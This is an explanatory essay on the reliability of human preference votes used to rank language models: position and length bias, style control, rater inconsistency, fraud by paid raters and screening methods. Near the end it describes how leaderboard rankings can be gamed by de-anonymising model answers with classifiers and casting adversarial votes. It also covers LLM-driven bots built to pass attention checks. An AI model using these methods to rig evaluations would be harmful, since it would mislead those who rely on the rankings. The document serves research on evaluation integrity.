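Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the site began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. In May it announced that votes from these battles would count towards the rankings, and that they favoured the model on the left. The users had come to talk to one model, and only clear choices between A and B counted. Some may have picked the first acceptable answer to get on with their conversation.

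Arena also found that models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the chat. Perhaps users had got used to that company's style, or the new answer fitted better with what came before. Arena now corrects for both effects when it fits the scores.

Randomizing which answer appears on the left protects a ranking from most of the effect of position bias. Suppose raters choose the left-hand answer 55% of the time when two models are equally good. A model that always appeared on the left would gain a false lead of about 35 Elo points, but if each model is on the left half the time, both benefit equally.

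Mikhailov and colleagues found that, excluding ties, raters preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of judgements on every quality except safety. Raters may have favoured whichever answer they read first, but the same figures would appear if the stronger models supplied answer A more often, so the result does not prove an order effect.

### Fatigue and time pressure

Tired raters apply finer distinctions less carefully and fall back on a habitual choice. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students, all native speakers of Setswana, over ten weeks as they labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. Their agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last. (In this version of kappa, chance agreement depends only on the number of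 labels.) Over the same period, two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row.

The students' speed was a poor predictor of their agreement. Their median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9, but most of that drop came early, while agreement was still high. The time between the students' labels was a better predictor. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. But the later batches had the longest gaps and the most tired students, and they overlapped with end-of-term deadlines, so it is unclear which of these lowered agreement. Labelling a tweet is also much quicker than comparing two long answers, so these results may not apply to that task.

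Reading speed also varies widely among raters who are doing the job properly. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities. The fastest rater had a median time of 108 seconds per pair, and the slowest 418. Reading both stories in 108 seconds requires a pace of 500 words a minute and leaves no time for the ratings. The researchers still kept the data from one very fast rater, a professional reader whose pace stayed steady. They also recalculated the result with each rater left out in turn, which tests one person's influence better than reading speed does.

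### Style control

An evaluator who has already collected votes can try to remove the effect of style afterwards. The method, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced to Chatbot Arena, adds style differences to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)))

As before, a and b are the strengths of the two models. Each z is a difference in style between their answers, and its coefficient γ (gamma) is how strongly that difference affects votes. The computer fits the strengths and coefficients together, using the same penalty as for an ordinary leaderboard. If two answers have the same length and formatting, every z is zero and only a − b remains.

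For length, LMSYS calculated z from

(length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B)

and then rescaled it. Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give a value of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. LMSYS did the same for the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If these coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, a length advantage of one standard deviation was equivalent to about 43 Elo points. Between two equal models, the longer answer would then win 56% of votes.

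Scale applied the same method a year later, with loading time as an extra variable. In both cases, the adjustment moved some models several places:

| Model | Ranking | Without style control | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | LMSYS, August 2024 | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | LMSYS, August 2024 | 6 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LMSYS, August 2024 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | LMSYS, August 2024 | 16 | 10 |
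| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scale AI, September 2025 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | Scale AI, September 2025 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Scale AI, September 2025 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Scale AI, September 2025 | 5 | 3 |

Models can share a rank on these leaderboards, which is why three of them start in sixth place.

Style control can also remove real differences in quality. A worked explanation makes an answer to a maths question both longer and better, and the regression may count the improvement as an effect of length. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and said it hoped to run randomised trials. The method also works less well for a model that is always wordier than its rivals, because separating length from strength depends on the relative length of two models' answers varying from prompt to prompt.

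A single set of coefficients may not suit every use either. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently when models used web search, so it ranked search models without style control while it studied the difference.

Even a perfect adjustment for style would not settle whether style should count. A numbered list helps someone following a recipe on a phone, and a reader who wants a short answer is right to mark down a long one. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers probably wants to know which one they will like as it is, so it should use the unadjusted ranking. If it plans to impose its own length and format, the adjusted ranking is more useful. A large gap between a model's two rankings means that its unadjusted rank depends heavily on presentation.

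### When careful raters disagree

Raters who all prefer the longer answer will agree with one another, so high agreement does not guarantee that they are judging quality. Low agreement is even harder to interpret. Kappa averaged only about 0.06 for the four careful students in the study by Zhao and colleagues, across four pairs of models and five qualities.

Raters agreed slightly more when one model was clearly better, as one might expect. Kappa averaged 0.10 for GPT-3.5 against the much stronger GPT-4o, and 0.01 for Llama 3 70B against GPT-4o, which were more closely matched. With only four raters, that difference could be due to chance, and 0.10 is still very low.

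Zhao and colleagues argue that these votes still have value. If several good models answer a question equally well, an even split in the votes records that accurately. But when such questions make up most of the data, they obscure the differences between models that show up on other questions, so Zhao and colleagues suggest giving those other questions more weight.

Some disagreement comes from raters' backgrounds. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Sap and colleagues, who found that annotators' identities and beliefs influenced what they labelled as toxic language. They also cite Santy and colleagues, who found that language datasets and models fit the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people better than those of others. The users behind Scale's leaderboard are more international, with 32% in Asia and 25% in North America, but 89% have a college degree and their median age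 is 31. Expertise also affects ratings. In the story experiment by Karpinska and colleagues, English teachers saw a large difference in relevance that crowdworkers missed when they read the stories separately.

Differences between countries or languages are easy to misread. Mikhailov and colleagues found that raters declared a tie on overall quality in 2% of Hindi comparisons and 33.5% of Urdu ones. On naturalness, ties ranged from 2.5% in Hindi to 95.1% in French, a gap surely too large to reflect how speakers of the two languages generally judge naturalness. The project had only 15 annotators for seven languages, so a few people's habits with the tie button could account for much of the difference. The models' answers may also be closer in quality in some languages than in others.

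### Noise or real differences

Raters may disagree because each vote contains some random error, even though they share a preference. In that case, the error averages out as votes accumulate. Or raters may want different things, and the average hides this.

The usual agreement statistics can't distinguish inconsistent votes from stable differences in preference. If 60% of votes on a set of questions go to model A, every rater may have a 60% chance of choosing A each time, or 60% of raters may always choose A and the rest always choose B. In both cases, two randomly chosen raters agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, which is exactly the rate expected by chance, so kappa is zero. But if the same people answer the questions again, they will repeat their earlier votes only 52% of the time in the first case and every time in the second.

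When two groups of raters really do have different preferences, more votes only give a more precise average of the two. Suppose 60% of raters are laypeople, who prefer A 60% of the time, and 40% are specialists, who prefer A only 35% of the time. Overall, A wins 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 50% of the time, an apparent tie. A hospital that therefore treated the models as interchangeable might choose the one its doctors like less.

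Most real data probably contain both. An evaluator can find out roughly how much of each by asking some raters the same question twice.

### Preferences made up on the spot

Asking a rater the same question twice sometimes reveals that they had no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people gave opinions on matters they had never thought about. People often form a preference when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. The paper argues that many of the judgements used in RLHF are formed this way, especially on moral and political subjects, but accepts that raters usually have real preferences when one answer is clearly better.

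Its measurements come from two existing datasets with scores out of 100. In PRISM, people rated chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers paired similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms.

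Some raters contradicted themselves. One rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety controls.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given an identical prompt and answer scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of these cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14. For instance, a neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model might seem balanced one day and evasive the next. These explanations are the researchers' interpretations. Because they selected the cases for inconsistency, the 25 out of 44 can't be used to estimate how often ratings in general reflect no real preference.

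Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest. The paper treats this as a sign that inconsistent raters are biased towards leniency, but part of the gap may come from the scale. A rater who scores almost every prompt between 90 and 100 can rarely differ from their own earlier score by 15 points. Dropping inconsistent raters would then favour people who give extreme scores, whether or not they had thought harder.

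Recruiting different people is unlikely to fix the inconsistency, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of it. Carelessness does not fully explain it either, since raters who had passed attention checks were also inconsistent. The problem may be less serious in pairwise votes, because a person can score answers inconsistently on a 100-point scale and still choose the same one of two answers every time.

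The paper also proposes that evaluators sort judgements by how stable they are, exclude or give less weight to those with no preference behind them, and interpret unstable ones with caution. It is still unknown whether a reward model trained on the filtered data would be any better. Repeating questions would also miss one kind of disagreement. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be consistent while judging different things. In that case, clearer instructions would help more than dropping either rater.

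### Working conditions that affect everyone

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that stress can shift the preferences of a whole workforce. They suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional reassurance.

A formula in the paper shows why more votes wouldn't help. If a fraction f of votes come from raters under strain, and strain raises their chance of preferring the reassuring answer by δ, that answer's overall share of votes rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, it rises by 3 percentage points, such as from 50% to 53%. That is a false lead of about 21 Elo points, which an evaluation with 4,900 independent votes would probably report as a real preference. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal the problem, since raters with the same bias agree more.

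These values of f and δ are illustrations, not measurements, and the evidence the paper cites on working conditions comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where people see violent and abusive material. The paper does make testable predictions. The preference for reassurance should grow with a rater's exposure to distressing content, and should be stronger for prompts about loneliness or crisis than for neutral ones. Testing the link with exposure would require records that only the raters' employers have. Votes that stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions, would count against the hypothesis.

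Students in the Setswana project agreed less as their end-of-term deadlines approached, which is slight evidence that shared conditions matter. But the project didn't record a common shift in one direction, so it doesn't confirm the hypothesis.

### Checks an evaluator can run

Each pair of responses should appear in both orders, with different raters seeing each order. If model A wins 58% of votes when its response is on the left and 48% when it is on the right, the raters' preference for A is about 53%, and being on the left adds about 5 points. This adds almost nothing to the cost of a paid evaluation, because the number of votes stays the same.

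An evaluator can recalculate the result using only pairs of **answers of similar length**, say those that differ by less than 10%. If model A's share of the votes falls from 58% to 51%, much of its lead probably came from length. But if only a fifth of pairs qualify, detecting a 55% preference among them requires about 3,900 votes in total. The prompts that produce answers of similar length may also be unusual, perhaps because they ask for a fixed number of words. Asking both models for answers of the same length avoids selecting prompts this way, but it tests the models under an instruction that ordinary users might not give.

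**Raters should have a "can't judge" button, separate from the one for a tie.** In the data from Mikhailov and colleagues, raters declared a tie on truthfulness in 72% of judgements, which could mean either that both answers were true or that the rater couldn't tell. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding an "I don't know" option to surveys changes the distribution of responses dramatically. If raters often choose the button for one subject, that subject needs experts. Some people will use it to avoid difficult items, so it helps to compare how often each rater presses it. Scale's separate buttons for "both good" and "both bad" are also worth copying, because an ordinary tie can hide that neither model is usable.

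**Hidden repeats show how consistent a rater is.** *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style, had two annotators label phrases as annoying or not, among other things, and included 80 hidden repeats. One annotator kept the same label on 61 of them and the other on 67, so two different people probably won't agree much more than about 80% of the time on the same task. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels also rose from 5.6% to 10.0% for one group of texts between two batches labelled on different days. Because the items came in random order, the shift affected all groups of texts alike and was less likely to distort comparisons between them. Evaluators can likewise mix models throughout the schedule so that no model is rated only by tired raters.

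Evaluators should report results by subgroup. To do this, they should record each rater's language, country and relevant expertise, and choose which groups to compare before looking at the votes. Raters' politics may also be worth recording when the prompts involve politics. Detecting a 10-point difference between two groups takes about 390 independent votes from each, and a 5-point difference takes about 1,570. With fewer votes, failing to find a difference is only weak evidence that there isn't one. An evaluator who makes 20 comparisons should expect about one to look significant by chance, and so should check any surprising difference with new votes before acting on it.

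## Careless and dishonest paid raters, and how to screen for them

Paid raters often earn the same whether or not they read the answers, so some cheat by clicking at random, which takes seconds instead of the minutes needed for a careful comparison. These raters want the pay and don't care which model wins, unlike people who cast false votes to change a ranking.

Cheating takes several forms, and a screen that stops one may miss another. Random clickers choose without reading. AI copiers paste the two answers into a chatbot and submit its choice, which may be sensible but isn't a person's preference. Automated accounts are programs that fill in the forms. Other raters work under a bought, rented or false identity, often because the job isn't open to them or pays much less where they live. They may judge carefully and well, but the evaluator's records of their country, native language and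 qualifications will be wrong.

### How random votes change a ranking

Arena doesn't pay its voters, but some of them probably click without much thought too. Zhao and colleagues call these votes apathetic. To simulate their effect, they took 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models, treated the resulting ranking as correct, and replaced a share of the votes with random ones. They then tracked three arbitrarily chosen models:

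| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places, one up and one down. Whether a model rises or falls is mostly luck, because random votes favour no model and pull each pairing towards 50%. If raters prefer model A to model B 60% of the time and a tenth of the votes are random, A's share falls to 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59%, and its lead shrinks from 70 Elo points to 63. Other leads shrink too, so in a very large sample the ranking should mostly stay the same. But the three models together appeared in less than 10% of the votes, and a few changed votes can swap models that have little data and similar scores.

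Zhao and colleagues give one rank for each setting, without a margin of error, so the five-place shift shows what can happen but may not be typical. They also point out that the share of apathetic votes among Arena's real votes is unknown.

In a comparison of two models, random votes mainly waste money. If a share r of the votes is random, the expected gap between the models is multiplied by 1 − r, so the evaluator needs 1/(1 − r)² times as many votes to detect it. This means 23% more votes if 10% are random, and about twice as many if 30% are. Votes copied from a chatbot can do more damage, because they may all favor the same model.

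### Spam, traded accounts and AI-written answers

Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a 2025 investigation by *Inc.* magazine into Scale AI's work for Google. Scale was supposed to staff a programme called Bulba Experts with specialists. According to internal documents, contractors flooded it between March 2023 and April 2024 with gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT models. A former manager said that nobody checked whether contractors had the required degrees, and that Scale once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. Some of those Scale caught got back in by hiding their location.

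A Scale spokesperson called the story inaccurate and said the company had removed spam before anything reached customers. The documents suggest that spam was a serious problem inside the programme, but they don't show how much of it Google received.

For *Scams and Shadow Workers*, AlgorithmWatch reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade rater accounts, mostly for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale. Outlier pays according to the worker's country, so an account registered in Spain or Canada is worth much more than one from Kenya or India. One Kenyan worker said he used a Canadian's account and received half the earnings. Another contact asked a reporter for a Spanish phone number and identity details so he could open an account, and boasted of getting ten false accounts ready for work each day.

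Some sellers were swindlers, and the reporters paid $100 for an account they never received. Outlier does catch some of the trade, since a man who ran a team of workers complained that it had blocked 40 of his accounts. The company told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and watches for suspicious behaviour, but it didn't directly say whether it could be certain that account holders do their own work.

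Copying from AI is better documented in writing tasks than in choosing between answers. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% used a language model. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, put reported use at nearly a third in crowd work that involves a lot of text, a figure that covers only people who admit it. A rater who only has to click A or B may have less reason to open a chatbot than someone who has to write a paragraph.

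### How common are automated accounts?

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, used OpenAI's o4-mini model to build a program that answers surveys by itself. It adopts a persona with an age, income and education, remembers its earlier answers, and imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typos. In 300 runs through 20 attention checks (questions meant to catch people who aren't reading), it failed 10 of 6,000 trials. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for an AI and hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. Current models are stronger than o4-mini, so an evaluator should assume that an automated account can pass any ordinary attention check.

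How common such accounts are is a separate question. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining a credible account on a platform that tracks its users over time. One of them works for Prolific, a marketplace for research participants, and Rothschild used to advise it.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded survey of the platforms. Prolific's detector for AI-completed surveys flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. In validation, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. With only 124 people, though, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.4%, so a rate below 1% is compatible with no automated accounts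 at all. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the detector because Prolific hasn't released it.

The other survey, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used its own tests. The failure rate was about 2% among verified humans, 6% among respondents on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. The two surveys' results differ for the better platforms, but both found by far the most suspect responses on Mechanical Turk.

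Many responses that look automated come from people. The same article describes how Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, and colleagues investigated Mechanical Turk accounts with a record of bad data. They showed the respondents pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, and 96% gave the Indian names, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. Video interviews then confirmed that real people were behind the accounts.

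### Checking who the raters are

The cheapest way to screen raters is to keep bad accounts off the platform. CloudResearch says it requires government identification and a matching selfie. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, says Prolific uses bank-style identity checks and more than 50 other pre-screening checks. Both descriptions come from the companies selling these services.

Identity checks fail when a real person passes them and hands the account to someone else. Checking the IP address doesn't help much, because the account traders AlgorithmWatch met use residential proxies, which route traffic through a home in the right country. CloudResearch acknowledges that people can still get in using stolen or compromised accounts. Unannounced requests for a new selfie make sharing harder, though an account owner who lives with the worker can still supply one.

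Scale's memos called for rejecting or removing all contractors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such a rule excludes honest people and does little to stop anyone with a proxy. If the work requires a nurse or a native speaker of Polish, a short live interview is a better check, and it costs little compared with a few hundred expert votes.

### Training items and gold questions

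Training items are practice comparisons, after which the evaluator explains the preferred answer. They help willing raters who have misunderstood the task and deter some who hoped for easy money. But a rater can work carefully during training and carelessly afterwards, or sell the account once it has qualified. Sellers advertise these accounts as "ready to task".

The evaluator therefore needs tests during the job as well. A gold question is an item with a known answer, mixed in with the ordinary ones. Suppose there are ten gold questions, each with two options, and the pass mark is eight. Of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of random clicking, 56 have at least eight correct answers, so a random clicker has a 5.5% chance of passing. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance.

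| Rater | Accuracy | Passes with 8 of 10 | Passes with 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clicker | 50% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| Reads half the items, guesses the rest | 70% | 38% | 24% |
| Careful rater | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| Copies an AI that is usually right | 95% | 99% | 99.7% |

A ten-question screening test stops most random clickers, but it also rejects 7% of careful raters and passes more than a third of those who read only half the items. A twenty-question test reduces both errors. Repeated attempts weaken the test, since a random clicker with ten accounts has a 43% chance of getting at least one past the ten-question version. The test also doesn't screen out raters who copy their answers from an AI, because they are more likely to pass than careful humans.

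Good gold questions are hard to find for preference comparisons, because in many pairs neither answer is clearly better. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend using a few tens to a hundred questions that have near-certain answers and look like ordinary items. They rank candidate pairs by how confidently a reward model predicts the preference, and suggest that experts check the top of the list. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's prediction matched the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

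An experiment with 90 raters on Prolific compared real gold questions with obvious attention checks, such as "Please select the first option". Raters who answered every real gold question correctly were more accurate on the rest of the work than those who missed at least one. The difference was smaller for the obvious checks, which a rater can spot and answer while ignoring everything else.

Choosing gold questions this way has two drawbacks. Pairs that are easy for a reward model are probably easy for a chatbot too. Many may also be easy because the better answer is longer, so a rater who always picks the longer one could pass. The evaluator should include some pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly right.

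Raters can also learn to recognise gold questions, so a long project needs a steady supply of new ones. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers flag gold questions when the evaluator has too few and must repeat them. Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that a group of workers can identify gold questions by pooling what they see.

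### Timing, repeated items and written reasons

A minimum time catches raters who click too fast to have read the answers. At 500 words a minute, reading two 300-word answers takes 72 seconds, so nobody can do it in five seconds. The check misses a cheat who leaves the page open while doing something else, and Westwood's program, which waits for a realistic time before it answers. An honest rater can sometimes decide quickly, for example when one answer is in the wrong language, so a very short time is a reason to review a rater's work but not to reject it automatically.

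Time limits can do harm, because a rater who expects a penalty for slowness has a reason to stop checking facts. In Fortune (2023), contractors who rated answers from Google's Bard chatbot said that an automated system flagged them for taking too long. Google disputed this and said that the contractors' employer, Appen, handled performance reviews.

Evaluators can also test raters by showing them a pair again later, with the two answers in swapped positions. A rater who clicks at random will choose the same answer about half the time, and one who always clicks on the left never will. But careful raters are inconsistent too, sometimes because they have no settled preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue. If honest raters repeat their choice 80% of the time, about the rate in the writing-style study, a rule requiring eight matches out of ten would reject about a third of them. A chatbot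 may well be more consistent than a person, so this test can favour raters who copy their answers from AI.

Asking for written reasons makes careless voting slower. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on whether AI agents leak private information, used Prolific raters who compared two possible actions and had to explain their choice. After three small pilots, the researchers set a minimum length for explanations, added warnings when a rater's answers contradicted one another, simplified the instructions and reduced workloads. Raters saw an AI-written comparison of the two actions only after committing to their own judgement, and could then correct anything they had overlooked.

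Raters are also most likely to use a chatbot when they have to write out their reasons. Scale told supervisors to run contractors' work through ZeroGPT, a tool that estimates whether text is machine-written, but such tools miss some machine-written text and flag some human writing. Similarity between many raters' answers may be a better clue, since *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* found AI-written survey answers more alike and more positive than human ones. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), asking workers not to use language models and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half.

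### Paying for care

Low pay encourages careless work. Justin Sulik, a researcher quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, blames much of the bad data in one notorious survey on a long, boring questionnaire and a fee too small to make up for it. But high pay attracts more fraud, as the trade in Spanish and Canadian accounts shows. Paying per item rewards rushing and paying by the hour rewards working slowly, so the evaluator has to check the work either way.

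A company can encourage careful work by paying raters a bonus for doing well on gold questions. Liu and colleagues analysed this as a game in which the company sets a base wage, a bonus and a pass mark, and the rater then decides how hard to work. In their model, the variance of the pass-or-fail result falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions, so going from 25 questions to 100 would reduce it by a factor of about 2.4. The decline is this slow because a rater who knows that the test is accurate can ease off until they are only just above the pass mark, where luck still affects the result. If raters worked equally hard whatever the rules, the chance of misjudging someone clearly above the mark would fall exponentially as the company added gold questions.

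Evaluators should set the pass mark for a bonus at the quality they want. If 70% earns the bonus, raters who can reach 90% have little reason to do so.

### Outvoting a bad rater

Using several raters per item can partly correct for what the screens miss. Suppose three raters judge a question that has a right answer, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

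If one of three raters votes at random and the two careful raters are each right 80% of the time, the majority is also right 80% of the time. Both careful raters are right on 64% of items, and they split on another 32%, where the random vote is correct half the time. The evaluator has paid for three votes and got the accuracy of one careful rater. If the third rater is always wrong instead, the majority is right only when both careful raters are, so accuracy drops to 64%.

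| Raters | All 80% accurate | One votes at random | One always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 89.6% | 80% | 64% |
| Five | 94.2% | 89.6% | 81.9% |

Adding two careful raters makes up for one who votes at random, but it raises the cost of every item by two thirds. Removing the random voter is cheaper if the evaluator can identify them.

### The Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote counts everyone equally. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that weights raters by their estimated accuracy, without needing any gold questions. As *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts, they wanted to recover patients' true answers from the answers on record. Applied to two-way judgements, it works like this:

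1. For each item, take the share of raters who chose A as a first guess at the probability that A is right.
2. Treating those probabilities as provisionally true, estimate how often each rater chooses A when A is right, and how often they choose B when B is right.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that A is right for each item, giving more weight to the more accurate raters.
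4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose A and B are equally likely to be right before anyone votes. A rater who is 90% accurate chooses A, and two who are 60% accurate choose B. The odds that A is right are then (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4 to 1, so the method gives A an 80% probability of being right, even though most of the raters chose B. A rater who clicks at random contributes a factor of 0.5/0.5 = 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. A rater who is nearly always wrong is useful, because the calculation in effect reverses their votes.

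The method needs raters to judge some of the same items, which rules out a site like Arena, where each visitor brings a new prompt. It also assumes, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out, that each rater behaves the same way throughout and that raters' mistakes are independent of one another given the true label.

Raters' errors are no longer independent if they collude, or if they copy the same chatbot without knowing one another. In a group of five, for example, two raters might be honest and 80% accurate, while the other three copy a chatbot that is right 70% of the time. The copiers always agree, so in step 1 the chatbot's choice gets at least 60% of the votes on every item. In step 2 the copiers appear to be about 85% accurate and the honest raters about 71%. Step 3 therefore gives the copiers more weight, which brings the estimated labels closer to the chatbot's.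 After a few repetitions the copiers appear to be almost 100% accurate and the honest raters only about 62%, the rate at which they agree with the chatbot. The final labels are 70% accurate, which is worse than either honest rater's own labels.

A more basic failure is that the method assumes every item has a true label, which a preference often doesn't have. If six raters like short answers and four like detailed ones, the calculation treats the majority's taste as correct and gives the other four high error rates. If an evaluator then dismisses those four, agreement rises because a real difference between people has been removed. For questions of taste, Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing raters' overall rankings of the models, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. This requires many votes from each person and can still penalise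 a group whose preferences really differ.

### Finding votes copied from a chatbot

Detectors of AI-written text can't check votes, because a vote contains no text. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, instead measure the information a rater adds beyond what a chatbot would give. The evaluator has a chatbot vote on the same pairs, then groups the pairs by its choice, for example all those where it chose A. Within that group, a rater's score is how often they agree with another rater about the same pair, minus how often their vote on one pair matches the other rater's vote on a different pair.

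Suppose careful raters choose A on 70% of the pairs in the group. A rater who copies an AI and chooses A every time will match a careful rater 70% of the time, whether or not they are judging the same pair, and so scores 70 − 70 = 0. Two careful raters judging different pairs would match 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If they match on 75% of the pairs they both judge, because they notice the same things in the answers, they score 75 − 58 = 17 points.

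The researchers tested this on 10,461 comparisons by Prolific raters and experts, after replacing some raters with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, voted at random or mostly gave the most common label. They measured the chance that a method scores a genuine rater above a cheater, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their method averaged 0.85 and Dawid–Skene averaged 0.68. In the worst tenth of trials, Dawid–Skene got 0.41 or less, so it tended to score cheaters above genuine raters.

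Dawid–Skene often did better when no raters were copying from an AI. The new method also depends on the evaluator's chatbot giving much the same answers as the one the cheating raters use, and in this test both were GPT-4. An honest rater whose answers happened to match the chatbot's would also get a low score.

### Removing raters fairly

All of these screens flag some honest people. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports, citing *Business Insider*, that Scale kept lists of contractors it suspected of cheating and of others it had "mistakenly banned". In *PrivacyAlign*, the researchers manually reviewed raters with many flags and deleted all submissions from those whose work they confirmed was poor. Deleting only the flagged items would have kept other votes from the same raters that were probably just as careless.

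An evaluator should write down the rule for removing raters before seeing which model is ahead, and whoever reviews flagged raters should not know which models they preferred. Otherwise it is easy to find fault with raters who gave unwelcome answers. Publishing the result with and without the removed raters lets readers see how much removing them changes it.

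## False votes and other ways to game a public leaderboard

A public site like Arena can't interview its voters or test them with gold questions, and some voters may have a reason to lie. An adversarial vote is one cast to change a ranking, regardless of what the voter thinks of the answers. Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so an attacker who wants to help a particular model must first work out which answers it wrote, a step researchers call de-anonymisation. Developers can also raise a model's ranking without false votes, by testing or submitting many versions of it.

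### Guessing which model wrote an answer

Language models' answers differ in vocabulary and length. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise 22 models from Chatbot Arena by the words in their answers, using 50 answers from each model to each prompt. With well-chosen prompts, accuracy exceeded 95% for every model. Answer length alone gave roughly 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

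Identifying which model wrote a leaderboard answer is easier than attributing AI-written text in general, because the attacker chooses the prompt and has a list of the possible models. A developer promoting its own model can also check how probable each word would be under that model. Zhao and colleagues built a detector of this sort for three models. It correctly identified 91% to 100% of the target's answers and wrongly attributed 10% to 13% of other models' answers to the target.

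Attackers are worse at identifying which model wrote an answer when they can't choose the prompt. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which models had answered prompts written by ordinary visitors. Their more confident guesses were right over 80% of the time for most models with downloadable weights, but only 40% to 50% of the time for OpenAI's closed models. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

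The 95% figure also overstates how well the classifiers would work on the live site, because half the answers in the test came from the target. On a site with 129 models, the target writes about one answer in 129. A classifier that wrongly flags 5% of the other models' answers would raise six or seven false alarms for every target answer it correctly recognised. An attacker who voted on every flagged answer would waste most votes on other models.

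### How many false votes it takes

Huang and colleagues then simulated an attack on a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real votes. Their attacker used a detector that was 95% accurate, voted for the target model whenever the detector recognised it, and otherwise left without voting. They counted every prompt the attacker sent as an interaction, whether or not a vote followed.

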